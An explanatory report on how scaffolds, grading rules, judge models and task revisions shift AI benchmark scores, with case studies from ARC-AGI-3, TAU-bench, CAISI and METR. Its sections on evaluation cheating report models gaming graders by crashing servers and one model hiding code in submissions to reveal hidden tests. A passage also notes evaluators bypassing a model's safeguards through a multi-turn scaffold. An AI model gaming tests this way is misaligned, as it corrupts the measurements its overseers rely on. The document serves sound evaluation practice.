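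These choices had an unusually large effect on scores in ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of turn-based puzzle games from the ARC Prize Foundation, a nonprofit. Players receive no instructions and have to work out the rules and the goal by acting. The technical report, *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), defines the score for a level as a human baseline number of actions divided by the number the player used, squared, with a cap for players who beat the baseline. A player who needs twice as many actions as the baseline scores 25%, and one who needs ten times as many scores 1%. An agent that forgets what it has learned has to explore again, and the extra actions lower its score.

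The standard scaffold gives the model a short prompt and no tools, and carries its visible reply over to the next turn. ARC Prize kept it minimal to measure a model's general ability, without help from a system that people had designed around the games. It had hired researchers to build scaffolds using three public games, then tried those scaffolds on the full public set. On one game, a scaffold from Duke University raised Claude Opus 4.6 from 0% to 97.1%. On another, the model scored 0% with or without it. Neither game was among the three used to build the scaffolds, so the example suggests that gains transfer unevenly rather than not at all, although ARC Prize concluded that gains from engineered scaffolds don't transfer to unseen games.

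According to OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (July 2026), the company was puzzled that its model GPT-5.6 Sol, which had solved open problems in mathematics, scored only 7.8%. Its staff read the transcripts and found that the scaffold discarded the model's private reasoning after every action. Sol could see its past moves and brief notes, but not the plans behind them, so it had to work out the game again each turn. Once the history passed 175,000 characters, the scaffold also began dropping the oldest moves.

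OpenAI then ran Sol with its reasoning retained and with compaction instead of truncation, as in its own products. On the public games, the score rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and Sol used about a sixth as many output tokens. OpenAI ran the test itself on games that anyone can study, so the result is weaker evidence than one from private games.

### The two scores for GPT-6 Astra

That test came with OpenAI's next flagship model, GPT-6 Astra, which launched on September 3, 2026. ARC Prize ran Astra on its unpublished semi-private games with both the standard scaffold and one called the Provider Adapter, which retained the model's private reasoning and used OpenAI's compaction. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives the score and cost at all six reasoning levels.

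| Reasoning level | Score, standard scaffold | Score, Provider Adapter | Cost, standard scaffold | Cost, Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% | $49,791 | $23,457 |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% | $38,166 | $21,298 |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | $48,090 | $19,285 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | $40,705 | $18,817 |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% | $37,317 | $18,147 |
| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% | $26,098 | $17,332 |

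The best score was 62.7% with the standard scaffold and 99.9% with the Provider Adapter, at 28% lower cost. Astra scored 34 points higher with the adapter and reasoning turned off than with the standard scaffold and maximum reasoning. When it solved a game at the same reasoning level in both setups, it used 49% fewer tokens with the adapter.

Changing the reasoning level made a difference of 45 points in the standard scaffold but only 3 in the adapter. In the standard scaffold, Astra also did better with no reasoning than with low reasoning. This may be because a model without private reasoning has to reason in its visible reply, which the scaffold keeps. But ARC Prize's policy is to run each configuration only once, so this result may also be due to chance.

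OpenAI's launch page, *GPT-6 Astra*, states that its scores are the maximum at any reasoning level, which makes the headline 99.9% the best of six single runs. The six averaged 98.3%, so choosing the highest added at most a point or two, and this mattered far less than the choice of scaffold. *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics* (Forlini, 2026) reports that the draft OpenAI sent to journalists before the launch gave 98.6%. That figure matches the run at maximum reasoning.

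OpenAI's launch table made a misleading comparison by putting Astra's 99.9% beside 7.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 30.2% for Claude Opus 5. OpenAI explained in a footnote that Astra had run with the company's own scaffold, which changed two settings, and that the changes didn't specifically target ARC-AGI-3. But Sol's 7.8% came from the standard scaffold. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* pointed out that the like-for-like comparison is Astra's 62.7% against Sol's 7.8%. TNW, a technology site, acknowledged that its own launch coverage had repeated the misleading comparison without the caveat.

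Astra is still far ahead of Sol on equal terms, but by 55 points rather than 92. OpenAI also knew from its July experiment that Sol did much better with the two settings changed. Sol would score about 22% on the semi-private games if its score there rose by the same proportion as on the public ones. That is only a rough guess, but running Sol with the adapter would have measured the actual score.

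ARC Prize now reports results from the two scaffolds separately and labels each result. It says the standard scaffold tests how models compare through the same minimal interface, while the adapter tests how well a model does with the features its provider designed for it.

### How large the effects usually are

Most scaffold changes have less effect than this one. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (2026) ran three open-weight models on 642 coding tasks in three scaffolds. The scaffold explained 0.3% of the variance in whether an attempt succeeded, and the model explained 2.7%. Both percentages are small because most of the variance comes from the tasks and from chance. The variance of a pass-or-fail result is at most 0.25, so the scaffold's share is at most 0.00075, which corresponds to a standard deviation of at most 2.7 points in the score. The same calculation gives at most 8.2 points for the model,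 so the scaffold mattered about a third as much as the model.

The scaffold mattered more for token use. Kimi K3 used 1.3 million tokens per solved task in one scaffold and 2.6 million in another. The gap can be much wider. *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents* (2026) cites an earlier comparison in which the number of tokens Claude Opus 4.5 read differed 65-fold between two scaffolds, while its scores on Terminal-Bench 2.0 were 52.1% and 57.8%.

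Other comparisons of coding scaffolds have found larger effects on the score. Zhang and colleagues, who argue for disclosing harnesses, report that Claude Opus 4.5 solved 45.9% of SWE-bench Pro in a standardised scaffold and 55.4% in Claude Code, Anthropic's own product. But small tests can exaggerate the effect. *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* (2026) reports that changing one scaffold setting lowered GPT-4o's score on 15 customer-service tasks from 66.7% to 40.0%, a difference of four tasks. Rerunning another model with no changes changed its score by two tasks.

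Results seem to differ most reliably and by the largest amounts when one set-up lacks something the model needs for the task, such as a calculator for engineering problems or a memory of its own plans in a long game. The choice between two competent coding scaffolds usually matters less, but it can still affect which of two closely matched models ranks first.

### The case for adjusting the set-up

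The best argument for changing a set-up after a poor result is that the set-up, rather than the model, may have caused it. Suppose a test is meant to show whether a model could help someone break into a company's network. A real attacker would choose the tools, keep good records and spend as much as the job was worth. If the tester's scaffold drops the list of machines that the agent has already tried, the agent will keep retrying them and fail, and the tester will report a reassuringly low score. An attacker with a better scaffold would get a different result from the same model.

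Keeping the original scaffold can also favor some models over others, because someone chose that scaffold too, often with older models in mind. In the ARC-AGI-3 case, OpenAI had trained its models to work with their earlier reasoning still in context. A scaffold that discards this reasoning puts models that rely on it at a disadvantage, even though every model gets the same scaffold.

OpenAI's playbook for outside evaluators calls avoidable under-elicitation a measurement failure. It gives the example of GPT-5.5, which did better on simulated network attacks when the scaffold used compaction. A small token budget can also hide ability. In AISI's *Measuring AI Agents’ Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios*, performance rose by up to 59% as the budget grew from 10 million to 100 million tokens, with no plateau.

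The argument fits the Astra result well. OpenAI had worked out the two settings on public games with an older model, and the settings then helped a new model on games that OpenAI had not published or used to tune the scaffold. They helped at every reasoning level and are ordinary features that any customer can use. For someone who wants to know what Astra can do in practice, 99.9% is the more informative score.

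ARC Prize reasonably replies that a truly general system should manage with the minimal interface. All the information needed to solve each game is there, and the model is free to write better notes. Running more tests can't settle this disagreement, because it is about what the benchmark should measure. A researcher studying how general a model's abilities are may care a good deal whether it can cope without features that the product includes, but a customer choosing a model has little reason to.

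A tester who accepts the case for adjustment still has to decide which failures to fix. If the file viewer loses the last line of every file, the failure has nothing to do with the agent's ability, and fixing the viewer will help on any task. If the agent misunderstands how passwords are stored, no scaffold change is certain to help, and the failure should probably count toward the score. Harder cases involve a trade-off. An agent that double-checks every step will make fewer mistakes on short tasks but run out of budget on long ones, so telling it to check less would improve its results on long tasks and worsen them on short ones.

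Testers can keep these judgments honest by making adjustments on practice tasks and leaving a held-out set alone until the end. On the practice tasks, the tester can improve the scaffold as much as time allows. On the held-out tasks, only plain malfunctions justify a repair and a rerun, and the tester should read every failed attempt and record why it failed. If the score is much higher on the practice tasks than on held-out tasks of similar difficulty, the scaffold probably fits the practice set too closely. In a test for dangerous abilities, a score that falls after reruns and exclusions is another warning sign, since removing obstacles should not normally make a model look weaker.

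### Matching the set-up to the claim

OpenAI's playbook ties the set-up to the claim for tests of safeguards too, and lists what evaluators should report in each case.

| Claim | Set-up | What to report |
|---|---|---|
| A system can do a certain kind of task (strong elicitation) | The strongest credible scaffold, tools and budget that a capable user would reasonably use | The set-up, the budget and cost, and why the set-up is a fair stand-in for the claimed use |
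| One system outperforms another (controlled comparison) | The same tasks, scoring and budget, with a shared scaffold or a standard set chosen in advance | The shared set-up, its cost and its known limitations |
| Safeguards withstand attack (safeguard robustness) | The strongest credible attack by the kind of attacker in question | The safeguards, the attack strategy, the scaffold and the budget |

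OpenAI wants evaluators who compare systems with separately optimised set-ups to label the result as a comparison of whole systems. For attacks, the scaffold can be part of the threat. When AISI's experts found a way round GPT-5.5's safeguards, they used OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, to build a scaffold that kept applying the same trick across a long conversation. A test with single prompts could have understated the weakness. According to the playbook, an unrealistically large budget can overstate a danger, so more elicitation doesn't always make a test more accurate.

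The scheme is sensible, but OpenAI has an interest in how people apply it. OpenAI suggests Codex as a possible shared scaffold for comparing coding agents, and Codex is likely to suit OpenAI's models. OpenAI also aims the scheme at outside evaluators rather than at its own launch pages. The ARC-AGI-3 row in the Astra launch table combined a strong-elicitation score for one model with standard-scaffold scores for others. By the scheme's standard, that supports neither a controlled comparison nor a comparison of optimised systems.

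### What the case for adjustment leaves open

The need for good elicitation justifies looking for a better set-up, but not for only one of the models in a comparison. TNW reports that Claude Opus 5, which had scored 30.2% on ARC-AGI-3, cleared every level in a scaffold that Nvidia built. Clearing every level doesn't guarantee a score of 100%, because the score depends on the number of actions, but the 30.2% in OpenAI's table clearly understated what Opus 5 could do with help.

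Smaller differences in test setup are easy to miss. On FrontierCode, a coding benchmark, OpenAI gave Astra an extra message asking it to avoid needless test files and follow each project's conventions. OpenAI disclosed the wording, which resembled part of the Codex prompt, and said it had not optimised the message for the test. Astra scored 64.5% and Sol 60.6%, but readers can't tell how much of the 3.9-point gain came from the message. For a safety comparison on the same launch page, OpenAI ran the models in a generic scaffold without the usual product protections, and said it did so for fairness.

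Equal effort is hard to define, even for a tester who wants it. *Finding the Right Fit* (2026) compares 66 combinations of model and scaffold. The best scaffold for Claude, GPT, GLM and DeepSeek models changed from one benchmark to another, while a scaffold called openJiuwen gave Kimi its best score on all three benchmarks. A shared scaffold will therefore favour some models, but giving each model its developer's own scaffold doesn't reliably produce its best score. *Agent Evaluation Reliability* recommends running the same models in several scaffolds, which costs more, and reporting how far the conclusions change.

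Choosing a budget is similarly difficult. McFadyen and colleagues recommend comparing generations of models at matched budgets over a wide range. But Astra costs two and a half times as much per token as Sol, so an attempt with the same number of tokens costs much more on Astra. A customer might prefer to compare the models at equal spending.

The score can also influence when a developer starts and stops looking for a better set-up. OpenAI, like the engineer in the login example, looked for faults after a disappointing result. In a dangerous-capability test, a developer that gets a low score from a weak first scaffold can stop there and truthfully say that it changed nothing after seeing the results.

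A better rule is to stop raising the budget when doing so no longer improves the score. AISI is trying to define "minimum informative budgets" by checking whether a model can still do more as its budget grows. This rule depends on whether scores are still improving, not on whether anyone likes them. However, a time limit or a cap on turns can make scores level off even though the model could do better without it. The rule can also be expensive, and AISI acknowledges that a very large budget may pay for tokens that achieve nothing. If money runs out before scores level off, the tester can report the result as a lower bound.

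The reader also needs to know how much searching the tester did. Two testers may publish the same 70%, one after trying 40 scaffolds and the other after trying one. A customer who plans to use the first scaffold that works should expect less from the model that was tested with 40. Part of that model's score may be luck, because the tester picked the best of many results, and the rest may depend on work that the customer won't repeat. Scores on held-out tasks correct for the luck, but only a record of the search shows how much work went into the result.

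Rerunning the other models fixes the unfair comparison. In February 2026, Epoch AI substantially upgraded the scaffold, environments and token limits in its version of SWE-bench Verified, and scores rose significantly. It gave the new version its own number, retested key models and left older results out of the default graph so that readers would not mistake the upgrade for progress in the models.

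## Changing the scoring rule or the grader

A tester who changes only the grading can apply the new scoring rule to saved answers, without running the model again as a scaffold change would require. This is called re-grading. It usually takes little time or money, so someone unhappy with a score can try several rules before publishing a result.

### From an answer to a verdict

Suppose a multiple-choice question asks which protocol encrypts a remote login, with Telnet as option A and SSH, the correct answer, as option B. The model replies, "B. Unlike A, it encrypts the session." A grader that takes the first option letter in the reply marks it correct, while a grader that takes the last option letter marks it wrong. Both rules are reasonable, since the first suits models that answer straight away and the second suits models that discuss the options before settling on one.

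Published graders differ on this point. *Same Outputs, Different Scores* (Hasan and Lwowski, 2026) examined the graders of eight benchmarks that ask questions about images. One of these, the industrial inspection benchmark MMAD, comes with 13 test scripts. Eleven keep the last matching letter and two keep the first. The choice made no difference for the models that MMAD's creators had in mind, but it moved a reasoning model's score by 9.5 points.

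The grader also needs a rule for replies that contain no option letter. When one question asked whether a part was defective, a model replied, "The object is a nail." MMAD's grader picks the option spelled most like the reply, which in this case was "Yes", the correct answer. Other benchmarks pick an option at random or mark such replies wrong. Hasan and Lwowski applied two of these rules to the same saved answers. Pixtral-12B scored 65.6% with the closest-spelling rule and 44.4% when unclear replies counted as wrong. Llama-3.2-11B's score fell from 74.1% to 52.2%.

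Neither rule recovered what the models had answered. Human readers checked 110 unclear replies and found that the model had committed to an option in only 23% of them, but the closest-spelling rule marked 72% correct. In 17% of the replies, the model had given the right answer in words, such as "No", but the strict rule marked these wrong. The other three models answered MMAD's questions with clear letters, so their scores there didn't change. A tester can therefore raise or lower one model's score by changing this rule, without affecting the other models' scores.

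Numerical answers need a tolerance. If the reference answer is 3.14 and the model gives 3.1, the error is about 1.3%, so the answer fails with a 1% tolerance and passes with a 2% one. A strict tolerance can fail answers that differ only by harmless rounding, as happened on CORE-Bench, while a loose one can pass answers produced by a mistaken method. The tester also has to choose whether to give partial credit, such as half a mark when a question has two correct options and the model picks only one.

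When a model refuses or returns an empty answer, the tester can count it as a failure, leave the question out or try again. The best choice depends on the purpose of the test. A customer gets no help from a refusal, so counting it as a failure makes sense in a test of usefulness. In a test of whether a model could help an attacker, the same rule can make a capable model look incapable, and an attacker may find a way round the refusal. OpenAI wants evaluators to report how many samples were affected by refusals.

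### Eight cybersecurity benchmarks

Berriche, Shalby and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmark Scores Are Pipeline-Dependent*, measured how much such conventions affect scores on cybersecurity tests. They ran 10 models on eight benchmarks with 48,662 questions in total, and varied one convention at a time where they could. Some changes needed only re-scoring, which reuses the saved answers and so isolates the effect of the grading rule. Others needed re-generation, which produces new answers. Both kinds of change moved some scores by more than 80 points.

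| Benchmark and model | Score under one convention | Score under another | New answers needed? |
|---|---|---|---|
| CTI-Bench (causes of vulnerabilities), Gemma-4 | 100.0%, leaving out unreadable answers | 0.2%, counting them as wrong | No |
| RedSage-Bench, Primus-Merged | 0.3%, if the whole answer must match | 80.0%, if only its beginning must match | No |
| SecEval, GPT-5.4 | 0.3%, with a limit of 5 output tokens | 81.4%, with a limit of 16 | Yes |

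The grader could read only two of Gemma-4's 1,000 answers on the CTI-Bench task. Both were correct, and the benchmark's rule dropped the other 998. With standardised prompts and a more flexible grader, the model scored 70.9%, so neither figure in the table was a good guide to its ability. GPT-5.4's score of 0.3% came entirely from error messages. The hosting service rejected any request for fewer than 16 tokens, and the grader found a few matching letters in them.

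Dropping unreadable answers also affected most of the models on a task in another benchmark, AthenaBench. The models had to rate the severity of vulnerabilities, and nine of the 10 gave some ratings that the grader couldn't read. When Berriche and colleagues counted those ratings as maximally wrong instead of leaving them out, the nine models' scores fell by a median of 55.9 points.

Rules for partial credit had effects almost as large. On tasks that ask which group carried out an attack, a strict grader accepts only one name, while a lenient one also accepts aliases and related groups, such as Fancy Bear for APT28. The choice of rule changed scores by up to 70 points. It isn't always obvious in advance which rule will give higher scores. On RedSage-Bench, a grader can extract a letter from the model's text or take the option the model rates most probable. Switching from the text to the probabilities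 raised Gemma-4's score from 45.7% to 86.6% and lowered Qwen3.6's from 85.9% to 59.2%.

Most effects were much smaller than these. The median difference was 1.3 points among the eight models affected by the choice of extraction rule. The extreme cases are mostly scoring failures. A developer would investigate if its own model scored 0.3%, but it has less reason to investigate if a rival's model scores 0.3% or its own scores 100%.

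Berriche and colleagues also ran everything through one standardised pipeline. Nine of the 10 models moved at least three places in the rankings on at least one benchmark. On a set of computer-security questions from MMLU, all four models that specialise in cybersecurity fell by three to seven places. But the pipeline involves choices too. It ignores formatting mistakes, on the grounds that none of the eight benchmarks is meant to test formatting. That is reasonable, but a customer whose software needs answers in an exact format might learn more from a score that penalises them. Berriche and colleagues acknowledge that several of their choices have defensible alternatives.

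### Changing the judge

The standardised pipeline uses a judge model. When Berriche and colleagues tried an independent judge, it agreed with the pipeline's judge on 99.6% of verdicts. Their questions have short answers that a judge can compare with a reference. Judges agree less when they have to decide which of two long answers is better.

Yorke (2026), in *Behind Aggregate Scores*, tested this on 500 prompts from Arena-Hard, a benchmark in which a judge compares a model's answers with those of a baseline model. She kept both models' answers fixed and changed only the judge's instructions. She also repeated every set-up unchanged, at temperature zero, to measure how much the judge's verdicts varied. Three runs of the default set-up gave similar scores of 52.8, 54.0 and 53.5, but an average of 21.2% of the prompts had a different result (win, loss or tie) between any two runs. These changes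 mostly cancelled out in the overall score.

Asking the judge for a verdict without reasoning lowered the score by 4.1 points. The judge rarely swapped the winner and loser, but it called ties on 43.5% of prompts instead of 18.5%. Telling the judge to put accuracy first barely changed the score, although it changed 26.9% of the outcomes, several points more than a plain rerun did. In a separate, less controlled comparison, Yorke replaced the judge, GPT-4.1, with other models. Gemini 2.5 Flash left the score almost unchanged and Claude Sonnet 4.5 lowered it by 4 points, though each changed more than a third of the outcomes.

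Changing the judge often affects models' scores more than their ranking. On *MLIRBench* (2026), a benchmark of reasoning about compilers, an alternative judge raised models' scores by 1.2 to 6.7 points and left the top three in the same order. *Omni-Persona* (2026), a benchmark for personalised assistants, reports that a stronger judge gave most models lower scores. The old and new rankings correlated at 0.91 on one overall measure, but only 0.66 on the questions the judge graded. The overall correlation is probably higher because that measure includes unanswerable questions, which were graded by keyword matching instead of the judge.

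So a tester can't count on a new judge to move one model past another unless their scores are close. Yorke's three runs with an unchanged set-up placed the same model 11th, 7th and 11th among 28. But a more lenient judge may be enough to lift a score over a fixed threshold. Yorke recommends choosing a few alternative judge set-ups in advance and reporting all their results, along with an unchanged repeat of each.

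### Episodes that never reached the grader

In an agent test, the software may record a score even when the grader never ran. *Silent Instrument Errors Reorder Agent Leaderboards* (Liu, 2026) found this on the Holistic Agent Leaderboard (HAL), whose maintainers publish detailed records of their runs. HAL's TAU-bench Airline test asks an agent to change flight bookings for a simulated customer. HAL ran nine models in two scaffolds, the benchmark-specific Tool-Calling and the general-purpose Generalist. On the 41 tasks that involve the booking database, the Generalist scored 13 points lower overall, and it scored lower with eight of the nine models. A reader could reasonably conclude that a general-purpose agent does much worse than a specialised one on a specialised task.

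The gap came from the grading. TAU-bench grades an episode only once it has formally ended. This happens when the agent uses a closing tool, such as a transfer to a human, or when the simulated customer replies with a stop signal. The Generalist often sent one last message and exited before either happened, so the grader never ran and the software stored a zero. HAL had graded 98% of Tool-Calling's episodes but only 51% of the Generalist's.

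Liu replayed the saved actions in a copy of the airline environment and applied TAU-bench's own rule to the missing episodes, without rerunning any agent. The Generalist's accuracy rose from 30% to 43%, and the overall comparison became a tie.

The tie is an average over quite different results. The Generalist still trailed with seven of the nine models, mostly by a few points, but Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 11 points higher with it. Most of the Generalist's gain came from tasks that only require looking something up. TAU-bench passes these whenever the database ends up unchanged, so an agent can pass without doing anything useful. Liu's re-grade treats both scaffolds equally but has the same weakness. On tasks that require a change to the database, the Generalist improved only from 28% to 33%. That smaller gain is more convincing, since in all 23 newly passed episodes the agent had made the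 required change.

TAU-bench replays the reference solution to check the final database, and HAL's saved records listed those steps as if the agent had taken them. Liu found such steps in 68% of 2,334 airline records. In 58 records, the agent had used no tools at all, but the record showed the complete solution. Anyone who re-grades these records without removing the replayed steps is partly grading the reference solution. In his first analysis, in September 2026, Liu looked for these steps only at the end of each record and so missed 73 Generalist episodes that had them in the middle. He corrected the figures in November.

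Liu also found that HAL had counted some model calls twice in its cost figures. The reported cost was exactly double in 70 of 134 runs and correct in 46, so halving every figure would not fix the comparison.

### Why re-grading is a new measurement

Liu argues that re-grading saved outputs is a new measurement with its own errors. His evidence comes from τ²-bench, a related benchmark with a command that scores old records using newer grading code. He tried the command on records from three kinds of task.

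The maintainers had announced that they were correcting the grader for the banking tasks and warned that old and new scores weren't comparable. In the records Liu checked, the correction turned some failures into passes but no passes into failures. It still reversed four of the 136 pairwise orderings among 17 entries and moved Gemini 3 Flash from ninth place to a tie for fifth.

A new release had changed the grading criteria for 14 of the 50 airline tasks. The release notes listed the changes but included no warning that old and new scores might not be comparable. When Liu re-graded 800 old episodes, 77 verdicts changed, some from pass to fail and others from fail to pass. Models' scores changed by between −7 and +2.5 points, and two models swapped places in the ranking.

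The telecom tasks produced the largest error. Some old records came from a "solo" mode, in which the agent works without a simulated customer and uses the customer's tools itself. The command recognised solo mode by looking for one agent name. Four files carried the name of a closely related agent, so the command rebuilt the environment without the customer's tools, and every replayed call to those tools failed. It printed a warning for each failed call but no error message, and reported scores 59 to 82 points lower than before, including one that fell from 99% to 17%. A similar file with the expected name kept its original score, which shows that the name check was at fault.

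Liu's claim is compatible with Berriche and colleagues' view that re-scoring isolates the effect of a grading rule, because the two apply to graders that need different information. A saved multiple-choice answer contains everything the grader uses, so changing the rule changes nothing else. An agent's record is a list of actions, so the grader has to rebuild the environment in which they took effect. The new score depends on whether that environment matches the old one, as well as on the new code and criteria. Someone who publishes a re-graded agent score should therefore document it as carefully as a new run.

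Liu reported the three HAL errors on September 3, 2026. On October 7 a maintainer replied that the team had reproduced all three and added notes to the leaderboard. The airline page now describes the Generalist's scores as lower bounds that readers can't compare directly with Tool-Calling's. In early November the archived records were still unchanged, HAL had not recalculated the costs, and τ²-bench had not replied to Liu's report.

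Liu proposes several easy checks. A leaderboard should show what share of episodes reached the grader, since "accuracy 30%, graded 51%" would have alerted readers immediately. It should calculate costs from top-level calls only and publish the ratio of the total for all calls to that figure, because a ratio of exactly two suggests double counting. Each recorded action should be labelled as coming from the agent, the simulated customer or the grader. Each score should be listed with the versions of the grader and tasks used to produce it, and anyone who re-grades should publish a list of the verdicts that changed. The re-grading command should stop with an error when too many replayed calls give different results from the originals. Maintainers should include a list of known errors in the downloadable archive, because people who already have the data may never see a note on a web page.

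These checks mainly expose accidental errors. A developer could try five grading rules before choosing one and still pass every check. Liu audited only two leaderboards, and he expects others to have similar errors because of how people build such software, not because he surveyed them. That is plausible, since HAL's maintainers had set out to make agent testing more rigorous and still missed these errors.

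### Grading by reading transcripts

A person sometimes has to decide whether a success should count. For example, the automatic grader in a hacking test may check only whether the target server has stopped responding. An agent can then pass by flooding the server with data instead of exploiting the vulnerability the test is about. Unless someone reads the transcript, the agent will get credit for a skill it didn't use.

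Hamin and Edelman, of the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), define evaluation cheating as exploiting a gap between what a task should measure and how the evaluators implemented it, in a way that "subverts the validity of the measurement". They divide it into solution contamination, where the model obtains information that gives away the answer, and grader gaming, where it satisfies the automatic grader without doing the intended task. In CAISI's own logs, models succeeded by flooding or crashing the server in at least 4.8% of attempts on one hacking benchmark. On two other benchmarks, the figure for all kinds of cheating was 0.3% or less, so disqualifying it would hardly change the scores.

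Disqualification can matter far more in METR's time-horizon estimates, where it cut GPT-5.4's from about 13 hours to about 6. METR fits a curve showing how a model's chance of success falls as tasks get longer, and reports the task length at which that chance is 50%. The suite has few very long tasks, so a few grading decisions on them can move the estimate by hours.

In the usual procedure described in METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR runs a model six times on each task. Language models, keyword searches and staff flag suspicious runs, and several human reviewers then decide which ones to re-score.

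The scoring rule mattered more for GPT-5.6 Sol. METR (2026) detected more cheating by Sol than by any other public model it had tested in the same scaffold, and published the estimate under three treatments.

| Treatment of cheating attempts | Estimated time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures (METR's standard rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
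| Count as successes | Over 270 hours | Beyond what the tasks can reliably measure |

Counting a cheating attempt as a failure assumes that the model couldn't have solved the task properly, though it may just have taken an easier route. Counting it as a success rewards the model for finding a fault in the test. Excluding such attempts removed all the data for several of the long tasks that matter most to the estimate. METR didn't consider any of the three resulting figures a robust measurement, and relied partly on other benchmarks and the long-term trend to judge what Sol could do. Publishing all three was still useful because readers could see how much the estimate depended on the treatment of cheating.

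### How much discretion remains

CAISI's definition makes disqualification necessary but leaves much to judgment. CAISI's *Background* explains that what matters is whether a solution violates the evaluator's intent, even if the model broke no written rule and didn't know the solution was unacceptable. This is sensible if the aim is a valid measurement, since a server crash doesn't measure the intended skill, whatever the model was thinking. But outsiders can't look up the evaluator's intent unless the evaluator wrote it down, and it can become clearer, or change, as the evaluator reads the results.

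CAISI's *Practices for detecting and preventing evaluation cheating* gives the old and new instructions for its hacking benchmark. The old ones limited the model to the information and files provided. The new ones allow it to download the target's source code, which CAISI later decided was reasonable because human researchers often do it. They also require the model to exploit the named vulnerability, which the old ones didn't, and warn that causing the same effect another way will count as a failure. Someone who applied the old instructions literally might disqualify an agent for reading source code and pass one that flooded the server instead of exploiting the vulnerability, while someone who applied the new ones would do the opposite.

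AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* defines cheating as reaching the goal by a shortcut the task shouldn't permit, through an action that is outside the task's scope or that the rules explicitly prohibit. Reviewers can check an action against the explicit rules, but they still have to decide what the scope covers. METR's definition covers exploiting bugs in the test environment and using strategies that the task disallows, and it leaves similar questions open. One reviewer may see a bug where another sees a realistic weakness, especially in a hacking test.

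Reviewers also influence the score by choosing which transcripts to read. Searching only the successes for cheating can only lower the score, while searching only the failures for broken tasks and faulty tools can only raise it. A developer can therefore push the score in the direction it prefers even if every verdict is correct. Comparisons between models can be biased in the same way if reviewers read one model's successes more closely than another's.

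### What a tester could decide beforehand

METR partly avoids this problem because its standard rule is to count cheating as failure, so its reviewers don't have to choose how to score cheating after seeing how each option affects the estimate. For GPT-5.4, they still had discretion in deciding which successes were cheating.

A tester can narrow that discretion by writing down, for each type of task, which resources the agent may use and whether it has to solve the task in a particular way. CAISI's new instructions cover both, and an evaluator who thought carefully about the purpose of the test could have written them before the first run. The tester can also decide in advance how many reviewers will read each flagged transcript and what happens if they disagree. The reviewers shouldn't know how their verdict will affect the headline number. Ideally they also shouldn't know which model produced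 the transcript, though they may recognize its style.

The instructions for reviewers are harder to settle in advance. CAISI started with automated reviewers that flagged too much, then checked the flags by hand and rewrote unclear rules where the reviewers disagreed. Freezing the first draft would have been a mistake. But the tester can do this work on practice transcripts and then apply the finished instructions to the real test. METR already chooses its scaffold on a small development set before running the main set, and it could develop its rules for identifying cheating the same way.

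Testers will still have to make some decisions after seeing the results. In one task, Sol hid code in its intermediate submissions that revealed information about the hidden tests, a trick a tester could easily fail to list beforehand. A very broad ban might cover it, but could also disqualify legitimate solutions that nobody had thought of. For cases the written rules don't cover, the tester can commit in advance to publishing the score with and without the disputed successes, along with the reasons for disqualifying them.

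## Changing which tasks count and how results are combined

Once every attempt has a verdict, a tester can still change the score by dropping or correcting some of the tasks or attempts, or by changing the formula that turns the verdicts into a headline number. Changing the formula takes as little effort as re-grading.

### Dropping and correcting tasks

Suppose a model passes s of N tasks, and the tester then drops d tasks, k of which the model passed. The score changes from s/N to (s − k)/(N − d). It rises if the model's pass rate on the dropped tasks was lower than on the whole test, and falls if it was higher. For example, if a model passed 60 of 100 tasks and the tester drops ten, its score rises to 64.4% if it passed two of the ten and falls to 55.6% if it passed all of them.

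A single revision can raise some scores and lower others. The maintainers of Terminal-Bench dropped eight tasks in version 4.0. Two were saturated, by which the maintainers mean that all the latest models solved them five times out of five, so dropping them lowers every leading model's percentage. The maintainers dropped two others because of refusals, which raises the scores of the models that refused. Both reasons are sensible, but the maintainers could apply them only after seeing results.

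A tester who corrects a task usually has to run the models on it again. Tier 4 is the hardest part of FrontierMath, a set of very hard, original mathematics problems. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)*, staff found faults affecting the scores on two Tier 4 problems in January 2026. One fault was in the grader, so Epoch re-graded saved answers. The other was in the problem statement, so Epoch ran the corrected problem again, but only on models that had scored above 10% on Tier 4. Each of the 48 private problems is worth 2.1 points. The cut-off saved money and probably didn't deprive weaker models of any points, but only models already doing well could gain from the rerun.

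Testers also need a rule for attempts that never finish. On FrontierMath, Epoch used different rules for different companies' models when the hosting services kept failing. For DeepSeek-V3.2, it drew a random sample of 100 problems and retried them until they all finished. For Gemini 3 Pro, it retried at least ten times before marking the answer wrong. For Grok 4 on Tier 4, it sent attempts with network errors straight to the grader, which usually marked them wrong.

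These choices made little difference at the time. Gemini 3 Pro scored 19% on Tier 4 with three unfinished attempts counted as wrong, and would have scored 20% if they had been excluded. But such a rule lowers a stronger model's score by more. A model that solves 80% of the problems it finishes would lose five points from the same three attempts.

### Three revisions compared

Three larger reviews in 2026 handled faulty tasks differently. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)* (2026) lists the corrections to that benchmark. Buchanan, Zhou and colleagues (2026) describe in *Benchmarks as Software* how they repaired Terminal-Bench 2.0 and released it as version 2.1. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) explains why the company gave up on that benchmark instead of repairing it.

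| | FrontierMath v2 | Terminal-Bench 2.1 | SWE-bench Verified |
|---|---|---|---|
| How reviewers found faults | AI-assisted review, then human review | User reports and an AI-assisted audit, then maintainers' review | At least six engineers reviewed each of 138 tasks that OpenAI's o3 didn't solve consistently |
| Faulty tasks | 147 of 350 (42%) | 28 of 89 (31%) | About 82 of the 138 (59.4%), from a benchmark of 500 |
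| Action | Epoch corrected 135 and removed 12 | Maintainers repaired all 28 | OpenAI stopped reporting scores |
| New runs | Epoch published new scores and kept the old ones on a separate page | 19 agents ran on both versions | None |
| Scores | Higher across the board | Up to 12 points higher, but lower for the two weakest agents | No corrected scores |
| Rankings | Similar | Correlation of 0.958, with moves of up to three places | No comparison |

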